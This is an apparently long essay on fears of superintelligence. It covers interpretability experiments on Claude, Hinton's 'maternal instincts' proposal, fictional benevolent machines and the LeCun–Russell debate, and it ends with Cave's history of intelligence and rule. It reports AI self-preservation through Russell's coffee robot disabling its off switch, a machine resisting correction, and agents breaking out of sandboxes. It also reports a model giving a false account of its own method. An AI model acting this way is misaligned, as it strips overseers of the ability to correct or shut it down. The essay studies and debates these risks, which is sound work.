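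The clearest sign that the words shown by the lens have some connection with conduct came from a training experiment. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted a smaller Claude model partway through its tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on answers that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, from 0 to 1, was 0.07, compared with 0.25 before the training. The lens now showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more often, and when the researchers removed those patterns, the score rose to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

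The lens can show only ideas that have a single word or word fragment, so it might miss a plan without a name. Its output is a list without grammar, so a reader who sees "threat" and "shutdown" can't tell who is threatening whom. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

The most serious gap is that the lens can miss habits. While Claude was continuing a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the patterns the lens reads. Claude went on writing fluent Spanish, because continuing a text is so well practised that it doesn't use those patterns. Gurnee and colleagues warn that bad behaviour could become just as automatic, and are not comfortable claiming that the lens is enough to monitor a model. Nanda expects it to miss things and raise many false alarms, and thinks its main use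 will be to suggest what to investigate.

### How alien a language model is

These experiments also bear on whether Harari's word "alien" fits language models. A language model learns by predicting what people will write next, which is easier with some understanding of what they believe and want. So there is reason to expect a model to pick up human ideas along with human sentences. The word suits AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, much better, because it learned Go entirely by playing against itself.

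The researchers told Claude not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied out an unrelated sentence. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the lens showed "bridge" and "damn". People who try not to think of a white bear have the same trouble.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the research, see many similarities between Claude and the human mind. They point out that in both, only a small part of what goes on is available to report, and that this part matters most for deliberate reasoning. They also warn against pushing the comparison too far, since Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its own past.

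The usual answer to this reply is that fluent speech can mislead people about what produces it. An actor who has studied a hundred surgeons may sound like one without being able to operate. The experiments also support this answer. When the researchers removed the most active patterns that the lens reads, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at reasoning in several steps fell almost to zero. Someone who judged Claude by its prose might not have noticed the loss.

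A model's account of itself can be just as misleading. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of it estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. It had learned how people explain addition separately from how to add. The researchers said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

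People also give false accounts of their own reasons. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces in photographs, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other one. Most didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Giving a false account is therefore not a sign of an alien mind. But people can usually guess one another's real reasons, because they have similar bodies, childhoods and needs. A language model's words resemble a person's, though it is still unclear how closely the processes that produce them do.

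Today's resemblance might not last. A superintelligence might learn mostly by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, rather than from human writing, and its human vocabulary might then have little to do with how it planned. The J-lens would be a poor way to find out, because it can only return words from the model's own vocabulary. It would produce a list of ordinary words even if researchers could point it at something like Lem's ocean.

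## The keeper that means people well

A superintelligence might be kind even if people can't read its motives. Those who expect this usually argue that greater intelligence brings better values, that builders can make it care about people, or that a secure and powerful being has no reason to hurt the weak. Even people who accept one of these arguments often dislike the prospect of living in its care, just as a patient may trust her nurses and still want to go home.

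### Whether cleverness makes anyone good

Moral convergence is the claim that as minds become more intelligent, their values improve and eventually become the same. The philosopher Peter Singer made a version of this argument about people in *The Expanding Circle* (1981), comparing reasoning to stepping onto an escalator. Someone defending his own interests has to offer reasons other people could accept, and those reasons soon apply to strangers too. A slave-owner who says nobody may own him because he feels pain and has plans will struggle to explain why he may own others who also feel pain and have plans.

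Many societies abolished slavery and judicial torture as they became better educated. But eight of the fifteen officials at the Wannsee conference of 1942, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. Better reasoning makes someone more moral only if they care whether they can justify themselves to others, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could reason superbly without caring about that.

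If moral convergence is true, people might not like the result. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that Hinton told an audience in Tenerife in October 2026 that people give chickens no rights because they think they are cleverer than chickens. A machine that counted the suffering of every creature might close the chicken farms, and many people would call that tyranny. In a 2017 thought experiment, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagined a superintelligence that understands ethics better than people do and wishes them well. It concludes that their lives contain more suffering than joy, that their will to live hides this from them, and that the kindest outcome would be for them to die out.

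The argument from security is that people are often cruel because they are frightened or short of something, so a being that nobody can threaten and that has all the energy it wants has no need to strike first or rob anyone. This would remove Skynet's motive for attacking people. It wouldn't stop a machine from harming people by accident, as a road crew can dig up an anthill without being afraid of the ants. The argument also applies only once the machine is secure. Until then, people could switch it off or build a rival, and it would have the most reason to act against them. A secure machine would give up little by being kind, but it would still have to want to be kind.

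### Hinton's mothers

Hinton thinks builders should try to make a superintelligence care about people. In August 2025 he told Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that technology companies were wrong to plan on keeping people "dominant" and machines "submissive". Egan reports his reasons in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Machines much smarter than people would find ways around any restraint, and could control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. Any capable agent would also soon try to stay alive and to get more control. Hinton therefore wanted builders to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even when it was stronger than they were. Otherwise, he said, it would replace them. He called a mother and her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

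Hinton explained the comparison more fully that December to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said that a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, that her hormones reward her for looking after it, and that she genuinely cares about it, whatever its abilities. People would have to stop thinking of themselves as masters, and only other machine mothers could restrain one that went rogue. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he told a Toronto audience the proposal was "the best I can do here, so far". He has also called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

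A machine that could rewrite its own code could presumably delete its instincts. Hinton answers that a mother may long to sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't choose to stop caring, because she knows the baby would suffer. Omohundro used the same reasoning to explain why a chess robot would resist learning checkers. If the argument holds, a caring machine would be hard to corrupt, but it would be just as hard to correct if it cared in slightly the wrong way.

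The comparison has its own weaknesses. A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or whether it gets vaccinated. A mother's care isn't always unconditional either. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected evidence that it depends partly on whether she has food and help, and that in hard times very large numbers of European mothers abandoned their infants. Mothers also usually expect their children to grow up, while the people in Hinton's comparison would remain babies. One of his Toronto slides said the machine should want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

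### Who decides what care is

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, told the same Las Vegas conference that he had framed the matter wrongly. She wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity, or choose to. Li was talking about powerful tools. Builders can take a goal from her objection, but it doesn't answer Hinton's question about what to do if machines stop being tools and people can no longer stay in charge.

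In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), B. Scot Rousse, a philosopher at Berkeley, distinguishes caring from catering. A system that caters gives people what they ask for. A good carer also helps them become able to run their own lives, and sometimes acts against their immediate wishes for their own good. A father who hides the biscuits from his children is caring in this sense. But a machine that treated adults this way would need some way to tell when it was entitled to override their wishes.

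Yudkowsky once proposed that a well-meaning superintelligence follow a standard he called coherent extrapolated volition. As Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes it, the machine would do what people would collectively choose if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This avoids locking in today's prejudices. But a woman who objects to the machine's decision may be told that a wiser version of herself agrees with it, and she has no way to check.

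Other critics object to the word "maternal". In *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026), the columnist Marie Boran calls the image sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural to women. Hinton could answer part of this by saying "parent", but the objection about self-sacrifice would remain, because he wants machines that care more about people than about themselves. People have long expected women to put others first, and it isn't clear that this has been good for them. Hinton also thinks AI systems can have subjective experience, and if he is right, his plan would build the same self-sacrifice into beings that feel.

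### Trying to build it

Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to build such a machine. Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate it. That argument bears on whether a machine could love anyone, but people's safety depends more on whether it would keep behaving as a caring one would, and a machine that simulated care might or might not do so.

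Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks the engineering is more straightforward. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own. LeCun would hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails, the main two being submission to humans and empathy. But Hinton started from the view that submission would fail.

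In November 2025 someone asked Hinton whether work on his idea had begun, and he replied, "Not really." Csaba Balogh, of Semmelweis University in Hungary, quotes the exchange in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) and describes a very small attempt. He reasoned that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother. In his simulated world, a few people become thirsty, and a "child" program can either bring them water or earn points at a task of its own. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the program has to replace it first. A "mother" program judges the child's choices during its upbringing, blocks the harmful ones, and then leaves.

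Balogh showed why care for people can't be just one more item in a program's score. Suppose that neglecting a thirsty person loses the program 10 points. If its own task earns 8, it brings the water, but if the task earns 12, it lets the person go thirsty. A fixed penalty works only while the rewards for neglect stay below it. Balogh used a veto instead. The program learns to rate every action from 0 to 1 for its effect on the other person, including what help will still be possible afterwards. It rules out every action rated below one half and chooses among the rest for its own benefit. If no action reaches one half, it must take the least harmful one. The trained programs caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, and the veto held however large the rewards became.

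The result is real, but it concerns a toy system. People wrote the list of harms in advance, and the program had a correct model of a world with only 27 kinds of situation. When two people could ask for water at once, the old ratings could permit the wrong action. The guarantee also assumes that nothing tampers with the veto, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep it, which is the choice Hinton's hope depends on.

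### Three kind machines

Novelists can skip the engineering and assume that the machine protects people. Their stories help readers find out what they would mind about such a machine, but are no guide to what will happen.

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), black robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town. Their directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they apply the last part strictly. They do the cooking because stoves burn people and the driving because cars crash, and they ban dangerous sports. They give drugs to the unhappy and operate on the brains of those whom drugs don't help. Their inventor, who has been trying to destroy them, wakes from his operation cheerful and remembers nothing about it. The hero, afraid of the same treatment, hastily tells a humanoid that he is very happy. Asimov's First Law, which also forbids harm by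 inaction, seems to require much the same of robots.

In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles in order to prevent war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and one destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Colossus later announces that it brings either "the peace of plenty and content or the peace of unburied death". It promises to end famine and disease, and tells its designer that people will come to love it. The offer might be sincere, but people have no way to refuse it.

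Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), are much more inviting. Machine intelligences called Minds run the ships and artificial worlds of a rich society without money. Its people live for centuries, do as they like and may leave. Minds can read people's thoughts but regard it as disgraceful, and in *Excession* (1996) other Minds shun a ship that does it. They are less scrupulous about manipulation. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a small robot blackmails a bored champion into entering a tournament in a cruel empire, and the tournament brings the empire down, as the Minds had intended.

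| Keeper | What people keep | What people lose | What happens to someone who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson's humanoids | Health, safety and comfort | Risk, work and the right to be unhappy | Drugs, then brain surgery |
| Colossus | Peace, and a promise of plenty | Privacy and self-government | Death, or other people's deaths |
| Banks's Minds | Nearly everything, including the right to leave | The largest decisions | An argument, or a lift elsewhere |

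Most readers would choose to live in the Culture, but the hero of *Consider Phlebas* fights for its enemies. He sides with these religious conquerors because they are at least alive, whereas the Minds are machines.

### Pets

Butler's machines kept people as people keep dogs, but the best-known version of the idea is from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Marvin Minsky*, a collection of his sayings, dates the remark to the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life* magazine, which carried *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a report on a robot in California.

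It is safest to describe the remark as attributed to Minsky, because he said the same article misquoted him on another point, a forecast that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years. He also liked to shock. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) reports that in 1993 a former associate of Minsky's begged a journalist to ask whether Minsky meant what he said, and to use nothing he hadn't said three times. The longer version of the remark is also harsher. It begins by saying that people might never get control back and would survive at the computers' "sufferance", and it presents being kept as pets as what would happen if things went well.

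Later speakers have often made the idea sound cosier. In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said it might be rather nice to be the family pet and be looked after, and that he had started feeding his dog fillet steak. But a pet's fate depends on its owner's other plans as well as their affection. HuffPost UK's *Are We Destined to Be the House Pets of the Robot Revolutionaries?* tells of a girl whose father killed her woolly pet, Peg Leg, and served it for dinner. He told her years later, and it became a funny family story.

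In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) objects to people becoming a superintelligence's pets, even if it always took good care of them. He draws on Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, whether or not they use it. On this account, a slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. A superintelligence that could overrule people whenever it chose would therefore dominate them, however kind it was.

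### What remains if the care is real

If a machine cares about people and is good at it, they need not fear that it will slaughter, neglect or exploit them. Nor need they fear that it will change its mind, if Hinton is right that it wouldn't want to. But besides the loss of control described in his gorilla problem, Russell worried that people would forget how to run their own civilization and become like passengers on a cruise ship. Rousse thinks they might even lose the capacity to care about anything. A machine that cared in Rousse's sense would see this danger and leave people some of the work. That would help, but people might lose interest in the work if they knew the machine was holding back for their sake, as a child tends to lose interest in draughts when she realises her father is letting her win.

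Sparrow's objection is the hardest to answer. Critics can reply that it would apply equally to an all-powerful God, yet many believers don't feel enslaved. They can also say that a machine unable to stop caring would lack the power to disregard people's interests. Both replies have some force, but the machine would still act on its own view of those interests, and people who thought it was mistaken could only try to persuade it.

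A caring ruler might give power back. Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of Franco's powers in 1975 and within three years had accepted a constitution that left him almost none. Spaniards no longer had to rely on his good nature, because parliament and the courts could have resisted him if he had changed his mind. Nobody has described a court that could resist a superintelligence, unless it were made up of other superintelligences. Hinton also relies on other superintelligences to stop a rogue mother, which leaves people dependent on the mothers as a group.

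How much people would lose under a kind keeper depends partly on what they have now. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa, and many of their parents have little say in how their countries are run. Such a parent might accept a kind keeper at once, and it would be hard to tell her she was wrong. But she would be choosing for everyone's descendants, and they couldn't reverse the choice unless the keeper agreed.

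## The claim that the fear confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate

Skynet and Colossus both seize power almost as soon as they can. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued for years that audiences find this believable because clever humans often want to dominate others, and people wrongly assume that a clever machine would too.

### Jet planes and eagles

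In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science adaptation of *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker says that fearing a robot takeover is like worrying that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. An eagle attacks because it is hungry, and nobody infers from a plane's speed that it is hungry. Pinker thinks people make this mistake about intelligence when they assume that a smart machine would want to dominate, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something."

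Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. Human goals come from natural selection. Ancestors who beat their rivals and gathered resources left more descendants, so the human brain combines reasoning with a desire to win. An engineer could build a machine that reasons without that desire. Pinker thinks a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

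The editor's introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) quotes his claim that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker attributes history's despots to circuits in the brain of one species of primate, and says no law makes every intelligent system a megalomaniac.

### Elephants and orangutans

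LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar argument in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They describe intelligence as an adaptation like horns or sharp claws, which help an animal survive but don't make it want to rule. Evolution gave even the simplest animals an instinct to survive. Machines have not been through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador conclude that a machine's intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

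LeCun and Zador suggest that people would more easily see the difference between intelligence and a drive to dominate if they had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which are among the cleverest animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear ranking. Males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. They conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

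The elephants are a good choice, since males and females are about equally clever but behave very differently. Female African savannah elephants, however, do have a ranking, mostly by age. Shermin de Silva and colleagues, who studied wild Asian elephants in Sri Lanka, suggested in 2017 that plentiful food helps explain why females there care so little about rank. This supports the view that intelligence doesn't create a wish to dominate. But it also suggests that animals compete for rank when rank gets them something, and a machine might have a similar reason to compete.

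LeCun and Zador also assume that people will set the machine's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces goals that nobody chose, and Hendrycks expects competition between companies to select AI systems much as nature selects animals. If either view is right, the machine's lack of an evolutionary past is less reassuring.

### Where Pinker and Bostrom part

Pinker's premise, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that intelligence won't give a machine bad goals, and Bostrom concludes that it won't give a machine good ones. Both inferences are sound, but neither shows whether a company is more likely to build a machine that serves people, like the shmoo, or one that destroys them, like the paperclip machine.

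Pinker and Bostrom disagree about what a machine would do to reach its goal. In Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), Pinker said that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals its makers program into it, and that staying in power, or even alive, "need not be among them". Bostrom could agree that power and survival need not be among its final goals, but he expects the machine to seek them anyway because of instrumental convergence.

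Pinker's reply to the paperclip story, that real intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals, fits badly with his main argument. If a machine's goals come from outside, it may have only one, and then it has nothing to balance, however intelligent it is. In the 2023 interview he came close to granting this. He called a machine that pursues one goal at all costs "artificially stupid", but said a neural network might be stupid in this way if its makers trained it on a single goal. He hoped engineers would build hybrid systems with explicit goals and constraints that they could inspect. The leading systems of 2026 still depend on large neural networks, whose goals nobody can inspect in this way.

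Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, starts from the same premise but finds it alarming. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he says intelligence can serve "really, really bad goals", whether people's or the AI's own. He wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems.

### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, Stuart Russell, who named the gorilla problem, replied in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Russell described a tiny simulated world in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button.

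Russell had made the same point in *Vanity Fair*, saying that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Like Omohundro's chess robot, this one protects itself only as a means to its goal, so it would do so even without an evolved survival instinct. Someone can therefore fear a takeover without confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate.

Zador questioned whether attacking the human would be the best plan, since people might retaliate. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the human switches the robot off, and a 10 per cent chance that people destroy the robot if it attacks him. If nothing else can go wrong, the robot delivers the coffee 99 per cent of the time when it leaves him alone and 90 per cent of the time when it attacks, so it does better to leave him alone. In general, attacking is the better plan only when the robot is less likely to be stopped by retaliation than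 by the off switch.

Russell replied that he had only described the robot's best action in the world as he defined it. That world contains no retaliation, so even a tiny chance of being switched off is enough to make disabling the off switch the best action. Zador's point is a good one about a robot that people can defeat, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might make the risk of retaliation very small. Zador said that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. But Russell also wants to prevent a robot that nobody can switch off.

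Zador's best argument is about the means a machine would choose. He compared the killer robot to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but strange. He thinks people focus on killing because it is one of the solutions that humans tend to choose. This is a fair criticism of many takeover stories, in which the machine goes straight to war. A machine that wanted to stay switched on would have gentler options, as Kornetzke argued, though some of them would still take control away from people.

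LeCun also objected that intermediate goals are much weaker than built-in drives. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? But people's intermediate goals can overcome very strong instincts. Long-term residents of Villa Las Estrellas, a Chilean settlement in Antarctica, must have their appendix removed before they move there, because the nearest major hospital is about a thousand kilometres away. They agree to surgery on a healthy organ, which no instinct makes anyone want, because they want to live there and can foresee what might go wrong. A superintelligence would be better than any orangutan at that kind of planning.

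### LeCun's brakes

LeCun accepts that a badly designed machine could behave like Russell's coffee robot. He compares the worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asks why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes. In the Facebook debate he listed five reasons for confidence, which the table applies to the robot. The last column lists problems, some raised by Russell and others based on the earlier arguments.

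| LeCun's reason | How it would help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no reason to stay on | Its owner may want coffee every morning |
| Engineers will build in safeguards | A heavy penalty for hurting people would outweigh the coffee | It is hard to list every kind of harm in advance |
| Engineers can add new safeguards later | They correct the robot when it does something unexpected | The robot may resist, if the change would mean less coffee |
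| Machines are physically vulnerable | People can smash it or cut off its power | A program can have copies in many places |
| A second machine can stop it | A specialised guard would beat a general-purpose robot | The guard needs safe goals too |

LeCun suggested using AI to control AI, with one powerful system setting the goals of another. He compared this to a technique in which one neural network produces images while another judges whether they look real. Bengio pointed out that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge never changes, the other network ends up producing only a narrow range of images that pass. A machine that learned to satisfy a fixed judge of good behaviour might do something similar.

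LeCun, who then worked at Facebook, also argued that people have long corrected powerful organisations through laws and incentives. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped choosing what to show people based on expected clicks. Russell said this proved his point, because a company serving billions of people had chosen the wrong objective. LeCun found it unremarkable, since the company had noticed the side effects and made changes. Both were right about Facebook, but they disagreed about whether people would get the chance to correct a mistake in a much more powerful machine.

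Bengio, trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not. The figure was only an illustration, but two people could agree on the odds and still disagree about the danger. With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to 8 million deaths.

### LeCun in 2026

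LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised 1.03 billion dollars in March, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). He still rejects the fear, but now puts more weight on the limits of current technology. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris in September that language models are not a workable route to humanlike intelligence. In Seoul in October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). He also expects AI to improve gradually, so no machine with superhuman powers would appear overnight.

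In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed their "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. If he is right, better engineering could have prevented the break-in, but the agents also did harm by pursuing a task, without any drive to dominate, as Russell had said a machine could.

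LeCun's plans for his own company make safe objectives more important. In 2019 he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching its goals in the real world. AMI Labs hopes to build systems that can "anticipate the outcome of their own actions" and plan. If it succeeds, LeCun will need the safeguards that he told Russell would be easy to add, because Russell's argument applies far better to these systems than to a program that labels photographs.

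### Explaining a fear and refuting it

LeCun also explains why he thinks other people are afraid. In Paris he attributed the warnings partly to "an enormous superiority complex", and he told Forlini that some safety researchers suffer from "paranoia". In November, according to NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would ban open models, which anyone can download, and leave Amodei in control. Amodei has said Anthropic never called for such a ban.

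People who fear superintelligence also question their critics' thinking and motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort the sceptics' arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved" and hope to reveal the critics' motives. One could add that LeCun has a billion-dollar financial incentive not to worry. None of this shows whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because vain, frightened and self-interested people are sometimes right.

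*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodies this kind of reasoning. Dated 1 April, it gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. The fourth says that our ancestors had good reason to fear anyone bigger than themselves, who could beat them up or steal their mates, and that "alpha males" in Silicon Valley are especially prone to this fear. The phrase looks like a dig at Pinker, who had been using it since 2015. The proof concludes that the belief in supersized machines must be false because it comes from evolution and not from evidence. Since machines larger than people already exist, the reasoning must be flawed.

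The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating an account of where a belief came from as proof that it is false. Pinker's argument doesn't depend on this fallacy, because he uses evolution to explain why people think intelligence brings a wish to dominate and gives a separate reason for denying that it does. It would be fallacious to conclude from the evolutionary explanation alone that no machine will ever take power.

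### What an account of origins can do

Where a belief came from can still affect how much confidence it deserves. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Suppose a woman has no other reason for this belief and learns that somebody slipped her the pill. Napoleon did lose, so her belief is true, but she should not be sure of it until she has checked a history book, after which the pill no longer gives her a reason for doubt.

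If something other than evidence causes the fear, the best candidate is our ancestors' wariness of strangers. In Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a psychologist argues that natural selection made people alert to signs of unfamiliar minds because strangers might attack them. The tracks of twenty people were more alarming than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon more alarming than a fishing pole. The psychologist thinks this also explains why people expect aliens to cross the galaxy to conquer us and ghosts to be vindictive, though nobody has evidence that either exists.

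But the wariness evolved because strangers sometimes were dangerous, so it resembles a smoke alarm more than a pill. An alarm that also goes off for burnt toast can still detect a fire. Its value depends on how much more often it sounds when there is one. The same is true of people's fear of a machine. Suppose someone's other evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that a certain machine is dangerous, and people then find the machine frightening. With invented figures, Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results:

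| Chance that people fear it if it is dangerous | Chance that people fear it if it is harmless | New estimate that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 80% | 10% |

In the last row, people would be just as frightened of a harmless machine, so their fear is not evidence of danger. The estimate goes back to 10 per cent, not to zero, because the other evidence remains. If the psychologist is right, the fear of an unfamiliar, powerful mind belongs near the bottom of the table.

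This counts against anyone who expects a takeover mainly because it feels inevitable, but not against Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which someone with no fear of machines could follow. To answer that argument, critics have to show that real machines won't plan this way, or that their makers can give them safe goals.

Many estimates of the danger combine argument with intuition. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction must depend partly on his sense of what is plausible. Evolved wariness or working among worried colleagues could have made extinction seem more plausible to him. Intuition can also make people too calm. Before Hurricane Katrina, some Gulf Coast residents stayed home because their houses had survived Hurricane Camille in 1969.

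## The claim that the fear describes the society that holds it

Pinker and LeCun trace the fear of a superintelligence to human nature, which is much the same everywhere. Other writers trace it to things particular societies have done, such as ranking people by intelligence, building companies that put growth above everything else, owning slaves, or waiting for the end of the world. On these accounts the fear is a form of projection. Each account implies that different people would be most afraid, so each can be checked separately.

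### Intelligence as a licence to rule

Cave (2017), in *Intelligence*, recalls the 11-Plus, an IQ test that tens of thousands of English eleven-year-olds used to sit. The test took a few hours and decided whether a child would go to a grammar school, and perhaps on to university and a profession, or to a school for future manual workers. Cave concludes that calling someone intelligent is also a judgement on "what they are permitted to do".

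Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces the idea that the intelligent should rule back to ancient Greece. Plato made the radical proposal that philosophers should rule. His pupil Aristotle used mental ability to defend the existing order, writing that from birth "some are marked out for subjection, others for rule". He thought a man without reason was a slave by nature and better off with a master.

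For most of the next two thousand years, this argument had little influence. Christians valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed to rule by inheritance or by the will of God. Cave thinks European politics revived it from the seventeenth century on. Republicans who wanted to replace hereditary rulers needed another way to recognise the best people, and Thomas Jefferson favoured a "natural aristocracy" of virtue and talents. Colonists needed a moral excuse for seizing other people's land.

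| Period | Who did the ranking | What the ranking helped to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth century BC | Aristotle, by the possession of reason | The rule of masters over slaves, men over women and people over animals |
| Seventeenth to nineteenth centuries | European writers on race, by supposed mental ability and by technology | Conquest, slavery and the destruction of other cultures |
| From 1869 | The English scientist Francis Galton, by inherited ability | Discouraging the poor from having children |
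| From the First World War | American psychologists, by IQ tests | Racial segregation and strict limits on immigration |

Galton invented the word "eugenics". In The Good Robot's *The Mythology of AI with Stephen Cave*, a podcast interview, Cave says that earlier philosophers had mostly written about the mind or the faculty of reason, which they assumed everyone had, whereas some people could have more intelligence than others. During the First World War psychologists tested 1.75 million American army recruits. In 1923 Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to place "Nordic" people at the top of a racial scale and Black Americans at the bottom. He also created the SAT, the American college entrance test. He later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless, but by then Congress had passed laws restricting immigration. In the mid-1950s John McCarthy and his colleagues named their new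 field "artificial intelligence", though they could have called it cybernetics or automata studies. Cave thinks the name caught on partly because intelligence was by then a prestigious word.

People who grow up believing that the cleverest are entitled to rule will expect a cleverer machine to rule them. Cave points out that H. G. Wells had already made this connection with aliens. The Victorian clergyman Frederic Farrar had excused the near-extermination of the Tasmanians by saying they had added nothing to the world's knowledge. In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Wells's narrator asks readers to remember the Tasmanians before they judge the Martians.

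Cave's history helps explain why being outdone by a machine can feel like being deposed. Turing noticed this too when he wrote that intellectual people had more to lose from a mechanical rival. But the history doesn't explain the fear of the paperclip machine, which claims no right to rule anyone. A person who thinks intelligence confers no rights could still fear it.

One testable implication of Cave's account is that affluent white men should fear superintelligence most. For centuries they have justified their position by their supposed intelligence, so if a machine is more intelligent, they must either give up their position to it or give up the belief that justified it. Cave suggests that other people might worry less, because people who claim to be superior already oppress them.

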